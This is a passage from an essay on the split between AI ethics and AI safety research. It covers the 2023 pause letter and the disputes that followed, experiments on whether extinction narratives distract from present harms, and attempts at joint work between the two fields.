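That suspicion became public in 2023. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a FAccT paper on the harms of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded with a statement. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that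 Gebru founded, argues that the harms are already here, that they come from the people and companies that deploy AI, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, thought AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence, a view that fitted neither side.

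On May 30, 2023, more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The company heads' signatures confirmed some critics' suspicion that a company warning of its product's power is also advertising that power, and may draw regulators' attention away from what the product does now. The following month, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their editorial.

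The argument behind these complaints has three steps: attention and money are limited; talk of extinction takes them from work on present harms rather than from unrelated subjects; and present harms therefore get less action than they otherwise would. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the second step in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks.

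Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, their rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, their rating of those harms' severity fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

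This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not distract readers from present harms. It doesn't show the effect of years of such headlines, because participants answered right after reading. The participants were also members of the public, whereas critics worry mainly about legislators, journalists, funders and students choosing careers. Survey respondents can give two risks the top rating, whereas funders have to divide a limited budget. Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich summary that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as proof that the claim about distraction is false.

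After the letters, governments and donors addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. Nobody knows what these governments and donors would have done without the letters.

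Talking about present harms may be a better way to interest the public in AI risk than warning of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilization and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for this.

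The separation must have begun before the dispute of 2023. Hoes and Gilardi trace the worry about misdirected resources to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, and interviews in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* record the same complaint about stories of superintelligence. But the dispute probably made the separation harder to undo, because people who had ignored each other's papers now also had public grievances.

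### Whether there are two camps

Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two opposing camps is mistaken, and that repeating it brings it closer to true. People disagree about many things besides extinction, including whether AI companies have too much power, whether anyone should publish powerful models openly and how much control developers have over where the technology goes. Their answers do not divide them neatly into two camps. Both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. The picture also leaves out security specialists, open-source developers, enthusiasts for faster progress and most people outside rich countries.

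The names of the two fields are part of the reason they stayed separate. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety issue for the people it affects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most of AI ethics would then be part of AI safety. They argue that this definition, though appealing, conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field.

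The publication studies cannot settle whether there are really two camps, because both sorted papers into two fields before measuring them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded sociotechnical AI safety, a newer body of work that brings social science into safety research and might have filled some of the gap between the fields. Roytburg and Miller found a large group of authors who published in both fields, which gives some support to Bristow and colleagues. But authors who published in only one field seldom wrote with those who published only in the other, so there could still be a real division between them.

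### What the separation cost

The separation has probably led to duplicated work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who keep to separate agendas may reinvent each other's ideas, but they do not trace a particular idea from one field to its rediscovery in the other. The best-documented complaint comes from another established field, natural language processing. Transformer reports that researchers in that field are frustrated that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. This is evidence that alignment's distance from universities leads to duplicated work, but not that its distance from AI ethics does. The charge would be hard to sustain for research on proxies, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cited fairness research.

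Researchers in the two fields make parallel arguments about how to evaluate AI. In each field, about three quarters of the papers outside the disengaged group discuss what counts as evidence for a claim about safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they are supposed to measure. They also quote safety researchers who studied probes, which are tools meant to detect from a model's internal state whether it treats a sentence as true. Those researchers warned that a probe might be detecting something else, such as the word "not". Jacobs and Wallach would call both of these problems of construct validity. A shared account of such problems would save each field from working out the tests again, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this the largest opportunity for joint work.

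A fix for one field's problem can also cause harm that concerns the other. Methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased the models' predictions against marginalized groups. A team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same kind of failure with incomplete objectives.

Separation has also been useful because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, it lets communities pursue different lines of inquiry without a forced compromise. Where the communities reached the same conclusion separately, their agreement is also more informative.

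### Attempts at joint work

People from the two fields have cooperated most easily on particular policies, which they could support without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Bristow and colleagues recommend broad collaborations, among other remedies. The full version of their paper lists joint letters supporting the inclusion of general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, limits on deepfakes made without consent, and legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.

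The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which holds a conference for both fields, is a more lasting attempt. Roytburg and Miller published their study of the divide in its proceedings in July 2026. They praise the association but observe that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. A researcher could therefore attend a joint conference and hear mostly from one field, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call compartmentalized coexistence. To prevent this, Roytburg and Miller suggest mixed review panels, and joint tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together.

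It is too early to tell whether IASEAI has changed how researchers work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, and Roytburg and Miller's data lack the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest machine learning conferences. Neither study compares collaboration before and after the association began. Meanwhile, the older venues AIES and FAccT have broadened on their own and now publish work on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), which used to be a topic for safety researchers.

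Roytburg and Miller also propose shared benchmarks, such as one that would require a model to both resist jailbreaking and treat groups fairly. Researchers in each field would then have to consider the failures that the other field studies, although a fairness test that relied on a biased label, such as healthcare cost, could still miss the harm.
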